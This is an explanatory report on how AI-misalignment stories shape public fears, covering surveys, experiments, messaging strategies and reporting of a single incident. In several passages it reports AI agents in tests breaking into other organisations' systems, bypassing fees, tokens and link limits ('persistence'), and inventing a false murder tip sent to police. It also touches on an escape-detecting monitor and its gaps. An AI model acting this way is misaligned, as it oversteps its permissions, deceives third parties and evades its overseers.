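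The remedies differ too. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) calls for public support for workers who have to change occupation. It cites a survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk, so such support might be popular, but it would not stop an agent from escaping its test environment. Slower development of AI could help with both problems. A truck driver and an alignment researcher might therefore support the same law for different reasons, and a poll on that law would not show which danger its supporters had in mind.

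Misalignment could cause job losses in some cases. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut recruitment costs, and the agent rejects every applicant because that is cheapest. The company still wants staff, so it can correct the agent and reopen applications. But if the company has stopped recruiting because another agent already does the job well, the software has no fault to correct, and the applicants will need help from elsewhere.

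## What risk stories do to people's worries: experiments and repeated surveys

Polls can measure how many people fear for their jobs, but not whether a story about runaway AI caused any of that fear. Survey experiments could test this. Researchers have run only a few using AI risk stories, and the largest was not designed to test whether people turn such stories into worries about hacking, fraud or jobs.

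### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say that warnings about AI causing human extinction make people care less about the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. All three ran in the United States between February and June 2024, and the second also ran in Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

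In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across topics.

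In the first study, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this "capability" question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

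| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
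| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 5%, three or four of those would look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

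The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a whole point. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of a reduction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, perhaps because losing a job seems minor next to the end of the world. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study.

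### Did everyday fears rise too?

In the first study, headlines about existential risk also raised concern about immediate harms, by 0.18. That was nearly two-thirds of the rise in concern about existential harm, although these participants had read nothing about everyday problems. This is the closest thing to direct experimental evidence that people translate abstract warnings into familiar dangers.

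The evidence was weaker in the third study, where the rise was 0.12 and no longer significant after adjustment. A small effect is still plausible, since every estimate for capability and likelihood was positive. A large effect is implausible, since the unadjusted P-value of 0.02 suggests that a true rise of more than about a quarter of a point would be hard to reconcile with the third study's result.

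Even a real rise in worry may not be due to translation. Someone who reads that AI could wipe out humanity learns that some people think it is very powerful, and may reasonably conclude that it could also do an accountant's job. Or the headlines may have made readers feel worse about AI in general, so that they rated it worse on everything. If translation is the cause, particular familiar fears such as job loss or hacking should rise more than, say, concern about biased algorithms.

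Hoes and Gilardi average the immediate harms together in their main results, so these don't show whether concern about jobs, privacy or crime rose separately. An average can hide such a change. If it covered four harms, and the headlines raised concern about jobs by 0.4 points but did not change the other three, the average would rise by only 0.1, about what the third study found. That pattern in the separate figures would support translation. An equal rise for all four would point to general alarm, and no rise for any of them would count against both explanations.

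A caption in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. But the study's three main questions were about what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter. None of them asked about fear or the respondent's own job. Participants did rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor way to compare job loss with human extinction.

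The experiments had other limits. People saw a few headlines rather than a full story and answered in the same session, so we don't know whether the effect lasted until the next day. Hoes and Gilardi let participants sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main results don't include the signatures. They did not record whether anyone took steps to protect themselves. In early 2024, people had not yet heard about AI agents breaking into real companies, so the same headlines might seem more plausible now.

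The findings also apply only to individual readers. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they do not show whether talk of extinction diverts regulators' attention or research funding from present harms. A government could neglect biased algorithms even if its citizens worried about them as much as before.

### Seven pages of bad news

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 Americans seven or eight pages of alarming excerpts and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. The excerpts came from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news report about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

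After reading the alarming content, people rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, though the questions about testing differed before and after. Hou and colleagues did not compare these readers with a control group, but in the main part of the study, both ratings rose slightly among another 718 people who read neutral articles about AI. The alarming content therefore probably caused the declines.

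Overall, the readers did not become more likely to expect AI to replace people. Their combined score on Hou and colleagues' six questions about this was 0.20 both before and after reading. At first sight, this is good evidence against the idea that people turn reports of AI risk into worries about jobs, because the readers came away thinking worse of AI but no more convinced that it would take over human work.

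However, most of the six questions had little to do with unemployment. Some were about whether people would want an AI system to manage their medical treatment or teach children. Only one mentioned people losing their jobs. On that question, the share who expected AI to put human experts out of work rose by about nine percentage points, excluding those who were unsure. The combined score did not move because readers also became a little less willing to be treated by an AI doctor, among other small changes.

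The nine-point rise is only suggestive. With so few readers, it did not meet Hou and colleagues' own standard for evidence, and it would also fail to reach significance after a correction for the 13 outcomes they tested. A larger study should analyse the question about lost jobs separately.

The study also could not show whether people began to worry about hackers, because the survey had no question about that. Such a question would not have settled much, since the excerpts named hacking as one way an AI system might seek power. The results are more useful on blame. After reading a long account of AI systems misbehaving, people held users and developers about as responsible for harm from AI as they had before.

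Other tests of longer material measured only fear of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but they had chosen from wide bands such as 40–60%, so a small shift in answers could move it a lot. More than half had put the risk at 40% or higher before the event, so they were not a typical audience.

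In a pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. People who are asked whether an article changed their mind may say yes to be helpful, so it is better to measure their concern before and after they read it.

In the first round of focus groups run by Engagious, participants supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a person's support for a "kill switch" is poor evidence that a story frightened them. According to Engagious, the Hugging Face story had a sizable persuasive effect in the second round, but Engagious had also changed other parts of the script and did not compare randomly assigned groups.

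### Making a danger feel personal

Unlike these studies, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how close a danger felt to the reader's own life, although the dangers it studied were not about AI. One of its two experiments randomly assigned 894 people to three groups. One group spent several minutes using an AI writing tool to write a story about how a cyberattack on satellites would disrupt their own lives. Another read an expert scenario about such an attack, and the third used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

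The danger felt closer to people who wrote about themselves than to those who read the scenario (by 0.38 standard deviations) or to the third group (by 0.90). The difference between these figures suggests that the scenario alone also made the danger feel closer, by about half a standard deviation. But the scenario described the everyday consequences of an attack, and stories about AI escaping control may have a weaker effect because few of them do that.

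In the other experiment, participants wrote a story imagining that cuts to science funding had left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist. Writing the story made the problem feel closer by almost the same amount as in the satellite experiment, but it had much less effect on what people thought should be done. Compared with reading an expert-written story, it raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations, versus 0.54 for protecting satellites.

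A story can therefore make people feel personally at risk without changing their politics much. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that the effects tended to be larger among people who had known little about the subject beforehand. If the same is true of AI, a story about misalignment might most affect the worries of people hearing of it for the first time, and a sample of regular AI users would understate its effect.

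### Before and after Mythos

Repeated surveys can show how opinion changes after real news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. In between, Anthropic announced Mythos, its bug-finding model. The center interviewed 1,241 people both times, so it could also check whether individuals had changed their minds.

| View | Feb–March | June–July | Change | 95% interval |
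|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Government regulation of AI is too weak | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| Opposed to new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |

Pessimism about AI's effect on the country did not measurably change. Among the people interviewed twice, it fell by 1.4 points, which could also be chance. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 points among the same people. It rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

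This suggests that people respond more to something they can see being built near their homes than to a warning about what a model can do. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the changes is unlikely to be due to sampling error. But people forecast the effect of AI over ten years in one question and said whether they supported or opposed a construction project in the other, and forecasts may be slower to change.

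Data centers also have critics who don't care about misalignment and may oppose them because of noise or the price of electricity. The survey did not ask for reasons, so it can't show how many opponents were thinking about AI at all. Some people may have been frightened by powerful AI and turned against its nearest visible part, which would be a kind of translation. General pessimism would then probably rise at least slightly, though the data are consistent with a rise of up to about two points.

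The Mythos news alarmed finance ministries but may not have reached many households. The share of people who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first survey and 76% in the second. Or the news may have worried people in April and been half forgotten by late June, which two surveys three or four months apart would miss.

The surveys also can't show whether Mythos made people fear for themselves. The center asked about worry over losing one's own job only in the spring and about privacy only in the summer, so neither worry can be compared before and after.

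### Is concern rising quickly?

By September, YouGov was reporting that Americans' concerns about AI were "rising quickly". This need not contradict the Annenberg result, because several events followed the end of its interviews on 19 July. News of the Hugging Face breach spread, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered other organisations' systems. In early September, Jacob Coxon's warning of an AI apocalypse went viral, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

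The timing only makes it plausible that these stories raised concern, because unemployment, electricity prices and the approaching elections were also in the news.

Survey results three years apart make it look less likely that extinction warnings simply frighten everyone who hears them. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals may have heard more of the warnings or found them easier to believe, as the liberals in Engagious's first round did. They may also have come to distrust AI companies for political reasons and become more willing to believe the worst about their products.

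Worry about everyday harms has risen as well. Research!America has repeatedly asked people to choose between two statements, one about AI's potential to improve life and one about risks "such as job loss, loss of privacy, or data abuse". The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. The share choosing the benefits fell by about nine points and the share who weren't sure fell by about seven, so a sizable part of the rise could have come from unsure people making up their minds.

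The organisation's chart is titled "As Americans Learn More, They Are Growing More Concerned", but its figures show only that concern grew, not whether people had learned more. They might equally have grown concerned because they lost work or because a company leaked their data.

Comparing only two surveys can also exaggerate a trend. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, but it had been 75% in Gallup's last survey before 2025. The dip in 2025 may have been real, or that year's sample may have been slightly unusual.

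Fear of extinction and fear of everyday harms have both grown, at least among some Americans. This would happen if people turned reports of AI risk into everyday worries, but also if they had become more negative about AI in general, or if unrelated news stories had raised each fear separately.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to assign stories to readers at random. Besides the loss-of-control story, the neutral story and the alarming story unrelated to AI, they should include a fourth that explicitly describes AI-assisted hacking, to measure how much a story about hacking raises fear of it. If the loss-of-control story raised that fear half as much without mentioning hackers, the translation of AI risk into fear of hacking would be a substantial effect.

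Suitable true stories are hard to find because so many of the incidents reported in 2026 involved break-ins. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would work for testing fears of hacking and job loss, since it involved neither. It wouldn't work for testing fear of scams, because the model posed as a witness.

After participants read the text, the first question should be open, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" Two people who don't know which text each participant read would record the harm named, who or what would cause it, and who would suffer. For example, they would record "It could get into my bank account" as a personal worry about hacking caused by the AI system, and "Criminals will use it on old people" as a societal worry about fraud caused by humans.

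Closed questions about society and oneself should come next, in random order. It may be worth adding a question about the average person, a level between the two. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that 48.6% of Americans saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. Respondents evidently think of "society" as more than the people in it, perhaps including elections or the economy. Someone who worries about society after reading a story may therefore not worry about their own savings.

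If 10% of people mention hacking after the neutral story and 15% after the loss-of-control story, such a study would need about 700 people in each group, or 2,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. To allow for people dropping out before a second interview, it should start with about 3,000, assuming it keeps 93% of its participants, as the Annenberg survey did.

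The researchers could also observe what people do. At the end of the first session, they might offer a choice of two links, one to a guide to securing online accounts and one to a page for contacting a member of Congress. If readers of the loss-of-control story chose the security guide more often than readers of the neutral story did, that would be better evidence of a personal worry than a rating from 1 to 5.

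Four weeks later, an interviewer would ask everyone the same open question without mentioning the text. The interviewer would record the answer and then ask what the text had been about. Some people who had read about a machine that its owners could not stop might remember a story about hackers. If they did so more often than readers of the neutral story, this would show that people's memories of the danger had changed.

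## How to explain alignment risks without causing the wrong fear

Researchers have not yet run such an experiment, but people who warn the public about AI still have to decide what to say. Some campaigners want to begin with harms that people already worry about, such as losing a job, and use that concern to win rules that would also cover misalignment. Others think campaigners should say outright that people could lose control of AI and that everyone could die.

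### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue for starting with everyday harms. They reason that when voters rank an issue low, lobbyists and officials decide what happens to it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In various polls, around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but this concern had produced little public pressure.

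In the Seismic survey, 60% of respondents were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should connect AI to these existing concerns, then use the resulting pressure to secure rules broad enough to cover catastrophic risks.

Trippenbach and colleagues also give psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. One, from terror management theory, is that reminders of death make people defensive. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat a well-known experiment in which thinking about their own death made Americans more favourable to a writer who praised the United States. The laboratories found no such effect, though supporters of the theory dispute the analysis. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have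 no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI.

Their message test is more relevant, because the messages were about AI. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times, so each person saw a typical message three or four times. Forcing people to choose is a good way to rank messages, but one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. The ranking also does not show whether anyone would sign a petition or write to a politician.

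Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, so concrete harms did not always beat catastrophic ones. One mental health message did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme, and a badly worded message about extinction could have had the same effect. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

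Jobs were the strongest theme, but that theme had a weakness too. Although people in focus groups cared deeply about work, they rarely connected it with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. A particular tragedy can apparently make people think about regulation, but this doesn't show that a campaign slogan could do the same. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that search figures are volatile.

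### Saying the worst plainly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. They put their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people who sound embarrassed by their real concern teach their listeners to find it embarrassing. He thinks officials and other newcomers respond better when someone states the danger plainly.

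Explaining the danger plainly also has a practical purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop AI development, and concern about what chatbots say to children gives nobody a reason to support one. A company can test its model and correct bad advice, but if the danger is a system that nobody can correct, finding the fault after training may be too late.

Soares relies largely on his own conversations and on endorsements of the book by people outside the field. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has briefed parliamentarians directly about extinction, and by December 2025 more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Some politicians will evidently listen to a plain warning. But those who agreed to meet may already have been interested, and politicians are not typical of the public.

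Public opinion gives some reason to speak plainly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, most Americans were already concerned about human survival, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that headlines about extinction reduce concern about present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages in October 2025, before the Hugging Face breach, so people may now find warnings about loss of control more credible.

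The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents extinction as certain if anyone builds superintelligent AI, but many experts think it is less likely. A reader who takes the title as settled fact may overestimate the risk. Campaigners can talk about extinction without claiming to be certain of it. They could say that some forecasts put the chance above 10% and others below 1%, and explain why even the lower figure might justify precautions.

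A story can also be concrete without being about an everyday harm. The Hugging Face breach, which horrified many people in Engagious's focus groups, was a real event with a named victim and an example of what alignment researchers worry about. Campaigners who tell such stories can explain misalignment without first talking about jobs or children.

### Would the support carry over?

If campaigners begin with everyday harms, the support they win may go to remedies that don't address misalignment. The table gives a rough judgement of what five measures would do.

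| Measure | Scams | Job losses | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds from banks | Reduce victims' losses | No effect | No effect |
| Help with retraining | No effect | Helps people who lose work | No effect |
| Age limits on chatbots | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Testing by outsiders before release | Helps if they check whether a model assists fraud | Little effect | Helps if they check how agents behave unsupervised |
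| Public reporting of incidents | Reveals new methods | Little effect | Reveals unintended actions |

Messages about jobs did best in the test, but job loss shares the fewest remedies with misalignment, because AI can eliminate jobs while working as intended.

Trippenbach and colleagues use suicides, not jobs, as their example. They suggest that public anger about those deaths could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks.

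For that to work, the testers would have to look for the right things. If a law required outside experts to check how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager, they might still approve a model that sends false reports to the police when it works as an agent. But they would already have access to the model and staff who know how to test it, so adding another test would be easier than creating a new programme.

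Incident reports also have to describe the model's misbehavior along with any engineering mistakes. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the earlier break-ins by Claude models to misconfigured test environments. That was part of the cause, but Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation. Someone who knew only about the misconfiguration would conclude that engineers should set up their tests properly, and would not learn that the model had misbehaved too.

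Another reply to the objection is that separate concerns can combine into a single cause. People used to treat air quality, biodiversity and energy security as different problems, but eventually grouped them together as "the environment". Trippenbach and colleagues offer this as an analogy, not a prediction, and concerns that never merged are easy to forget. They accept that a campaign could win age limits on chatbots and get no further, or that opponents could dismiss it as a moral panic.

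Campaigners may also lose people's trust if the harm they predict does not happen. For example, if a campaign relies on the forecast about entry-level office jobs that Slingshot Strategies put to its respondents, and that forecast turns out to be wrong, people may ignore what the campaign says about misalignment too.

Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms can be harmful. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. In experiments by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), people who had received many false alarms were somewhat less likely to follow advice, but they made better decisions when forecasts included a probability.

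Warnings of extinction carry the same risk. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe this decade thinks it probably won't happen. If campaigners leave out the number and announce that catastrophe is coming, they will probably look wrong in ten years even if the forecaster was right.

### Finding out what people need to know

Before choosing a message, campaigners could find out what people already believe about the danger. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out a method for this in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). A mental model is a person's idea of how something works.

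Researchers first work with specialists to map what causes a danger, what it leads to and where people could intervene. They then interview a few dozen lay people, starting with an open question such as "Tell me about radon" to avoid suggesting answers. Next, they give a larger group a questionnaire to measure how common each belief is. They compare these beliefs with the map, pick out the gaps that could lead to bad decisions and write a text to fill them. Finally, they test the text on readers and revise it.

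Radon is a radioactive gas that can seep into houses from the ground. In interviews, some people said they thought it contaminated a house permanently. Half of any radon decays in about four days, so a homeowner can solve the problem by keeping new radon out. People who think a contaminated house is ruined may prefer not to test theirs. Correcting that belief is more useful than explaining radioactivity.

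Researchers could make a similar map of how AI agents get round restrictions. Fortune reports that most of the behaviour Anthropic disclosed in October was of this kind. Anthropic calls it "persistence", meaning that Claude looks for a way round a restriction when it should stop because it cannot complete the task as given.

An explanation might begin with training, which can teach a model to finish tasks without reliably teaching it when to give up. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. The explanation might then describe an agent that meets an obstacle, such as a fee to see some data. The agent's tools and permissions determine whether it can get past the obstacle, and monitoring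 determines whether anyone stops it.

| Part of the map | What specialists might say | What a lay person might believe | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent is trying to finish its task | The agent hates people, or a criminal controls it | Whom to hold responsible |
| Obstacle | The agent may look for another way | A program stops when it meets a barrier | Whether to leave an agent unattended |
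| Access | Permissions limit what the agent can do | AI can get into anything | Which accounts to connect |
| Monitoring | The developer may notice only weeks later | The developer sees everything at once | Whether to support outside checks |
| Victim | Often the organisation that runs the website | Me | Whether to change passwords |

The lay beliefs in the table are guesses that interviews would have to confirm or replace. An interviewer could ask, "What do you think happens when an AI agent can't do what someone has asked it to do?" The question does not mention hacking, so anyone who brings up hacking thought of it themselves.

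Li and colleagues found that participants were often unaware of problems in how companies design and release AI systems, so interviews would probably find gaps in people's knowledge of what causes AI risks. Even people who use AI competently may therefore need to hear that a developer's choices affect whether an agent stops at a restriction.

Writers can also use the map to decide what to leave out. For example, Claude sometimes used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. A security engineer would want to know this, but it would not affect any decision most readers have to make.

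### Fear when there is little to do

Readers who understand a danger may still be frightened and have no idea what to do. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, an influential theory proposed in 1992, describes how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore it. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear, for instance by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

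A smoker may look away from a picture of a diseased lung, but may call a clinic if its phone number is next to the picture.

Witte and Allen (2000) combined the results of experiments on fear appeals and found that strong appeals changed behaviour most when they came with strong efficacy information, which tells people what they can do and whether it works. Strong appeals without this information produced the most defensive reactions. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) combined only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. They found very few, but in those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

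Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) conducted a much larger review, of 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. They found that fear appeals had a modest positive effect on average, of 0.29 standard deviations, and worked better with efficacy information. But they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The reviews therefore disagree about whether fear without a remedy is harmful or just less effective.

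Most of this research is about health, where people can often do something by themselves, such as quit smoking. Members of the public can't align an AI model by themselves. Witte's theory may help explain why someone who hears about runaway AI would change a password, since this relieves the fear without affecting the danger, though this too is an inference.

A citizen can do very little alone about misalignment, and a writer who suggests otherwise encourages readers to choose the wrong remedy. Honest information about what would help would explain who can act. Developers can improve their training and monitoring and limit what their agents can access, and legislators can require developers to allow outside checks.

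A good explanation of alignment risks would also include precautions for people who use agents themselves, such as connecting only the accounts an agent needs and having it ask before it spends money or sends a message. These steps give a household some protection against its own agent, but they don't make the model better aligned or protect anyone from other people's agents.

Writers should be just as honest about political action. One letter to a member of Congress is very unlikely to decide whether a law on outside testing passes, but thousands of letters might. Writers can say this and name the bill, so that readers know what to ask for. They can also honestly tell readers that they don't need to do anything tonight.

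News about companies' safety work can reassure people too much. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Because it looks for escape attempts, it won't necessarily detect a model that fills in a public form, yet a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic now has its agents under control.

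### Stating numbers and doubts

Writers may leave out uncertainty because they think including it will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with more than 5,700 people in total. People trusted a number and its source only slightly less when the number came with a range. Their trust fell more when they were told only that the true figure could be higher or lower.

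Words such as "likely" can mislead even when writers define them. Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed people sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, which use "very likely" for a chance above 90%. Many people thought it meant a much lower chance. Readers understood the sentences better when the number appeared beside the words.

Numbers can also cause unnecessary alarm. In 1995 British women heard that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and by one estimate there were 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year. If AI doubled the number of break-ins at banks, journalists would need to report the old and new rates, not just the doubling.

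Writers often don't know the rate of misaligned behaviour. Five reported incidents could come from a hundred tests or from a hundred million. Without the number of tests, it is better to say that the rate is unknown than to call the behaviour rare or common.

### Three ways to tell the Philadelphia story

Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October 2026 shows how much readers' fears can depend on the way an incident is described. The company grouped the unintended actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

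Reporters emphasised different parts of the story. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) suggests burglary, which is a poor description of submitting a form. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) focuses on the anger of the police. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) is a drier headline and closer to what Anthropic had described.

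An alarming version might go like this:

> An AI has started lying to the police. Late one Saturday night in July, a model made by Anthropic posed as a witness to an unsolved murder, and the company didn't notice for ten weeks. Its models have also broken into other organisations' computers and misused government websites. If they can get past the government, they can get past your bank. Change your passwords tonight, before an AI names you as a suspect.

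Much of this is true, but it leaves out that the tip went to spam, so the incident seems more harmful than it was. The words "has started lying" suggest a settled habit or plan, but the model was carrying out a made-up task in a test. The tip did not name a suspect. The writer also turns a story about a police form into one about a bank account in a single sentence, then recommends a remedy that would not have stopped the model from using a public form.

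A dismissive version might use other facts from the same case:

> A chatbot filled in a web form during a test. The unsigned message went to spam, and no detective read it. Nobody had told the model not to submit forms, so it did nothing wrong. Anthropic has dealt with the problem. Police get false tips all the time, and this one is unusual only because it was publicized.

A dismissive account of the model's false tip treats a lucky outcome as proof that the danger was small. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank, even though its message asked the police to get in touch. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If the model had named a real person and left a phone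 number, a detective might have wasted days on the tip.

This version also attributes the problem entirely to a gap in the instructions. The gap helps to explain why the model used the form, but not why it invented a memory of seeing someone near a murder. "Dealt with" also wrongly suggests that Anthropic has solved the problem. Сизов reports that the company will keep live internet access off in its internal tests until it is confident it can control its agents.

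A calibrated version has to be longer:

In July an AI model made by Anthropic sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. No criminal was involved, and nobody had asked the model to deceive the police. Anthropic had told it to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for tips. The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic noticed it ten weeks later and told the police nine days after that. The case shows that an AI system can do something its developer didn't want, and that the developer may not find out for weeks. Researchers worry about this because a more capable system could do serious damage in that time, though one false tip doesn't show how often such things happen. The model used a public form, so this is no reason to change your passwords. Anthropic has also reported that its models used a software flaw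 to run commands on a server, but the people who run the server have to fix a flaw like that, and a new bank password wouldn't help. If you use an AI agent, you can ask it to check with you before it sends anything. Anthropic has cut its internal tests off from the live internet and is changing how it trains its models, but it is too early to say whether the new training will work.

This version avoids misleading readers about the size of the problem by giving both the small harm and the long delay, and by stating that the rate is unknown. It also avoids misleading them about the cause by making clear that no criminal was involved and explaining what Anthropic had told the model to do. It includes the precaution useful to people who have agents and leaves the rest to the developer and the server's owners.

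The simpler claim that the disclosure had nothing to do with hacking would be true of the false tip but not of the software flaw. A reader who later learned about the flaw would have good reason to distrust a writer who had made that claim. The writer also could not promise that no bank was involved, because Anthropic did not name the organisations.

Most of these facts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see the case. But the police checked one of the most important ones themselves. Fortune reports that they found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it was marked as spam.

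Most people may see only the headline of even a careful article. "AI model sends police false murder tip" is accurate but leaves readers to imagine the consequences. "AI model sent police a false murder tip in company test; it went to spam" gives a better sense of the incident's scale, but leaves out the ten weeks. An editor with room for only one of these details will probably make the story either too alarming or too easy to dismiss.

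The calibrated version is untested, and readers may still make the errors it was written to avoid. The sentence about passwords could even cause the fear it is meant to prevent, because some readers may not have connected the story with their own accounts until they read it. Articles denying the encryption rumour ran the same risk.

Researchers could test this by removing the two sentences about passwords from a random half of the copies, then asking everyone to retell the story and say what, if anything, it made them worry about. If readers of the full version were more likely to mention their bank accounts, the sentences would be doing harm. If they were less likely to mention them and could still explain what the model had done wrong, the sentences should stay.
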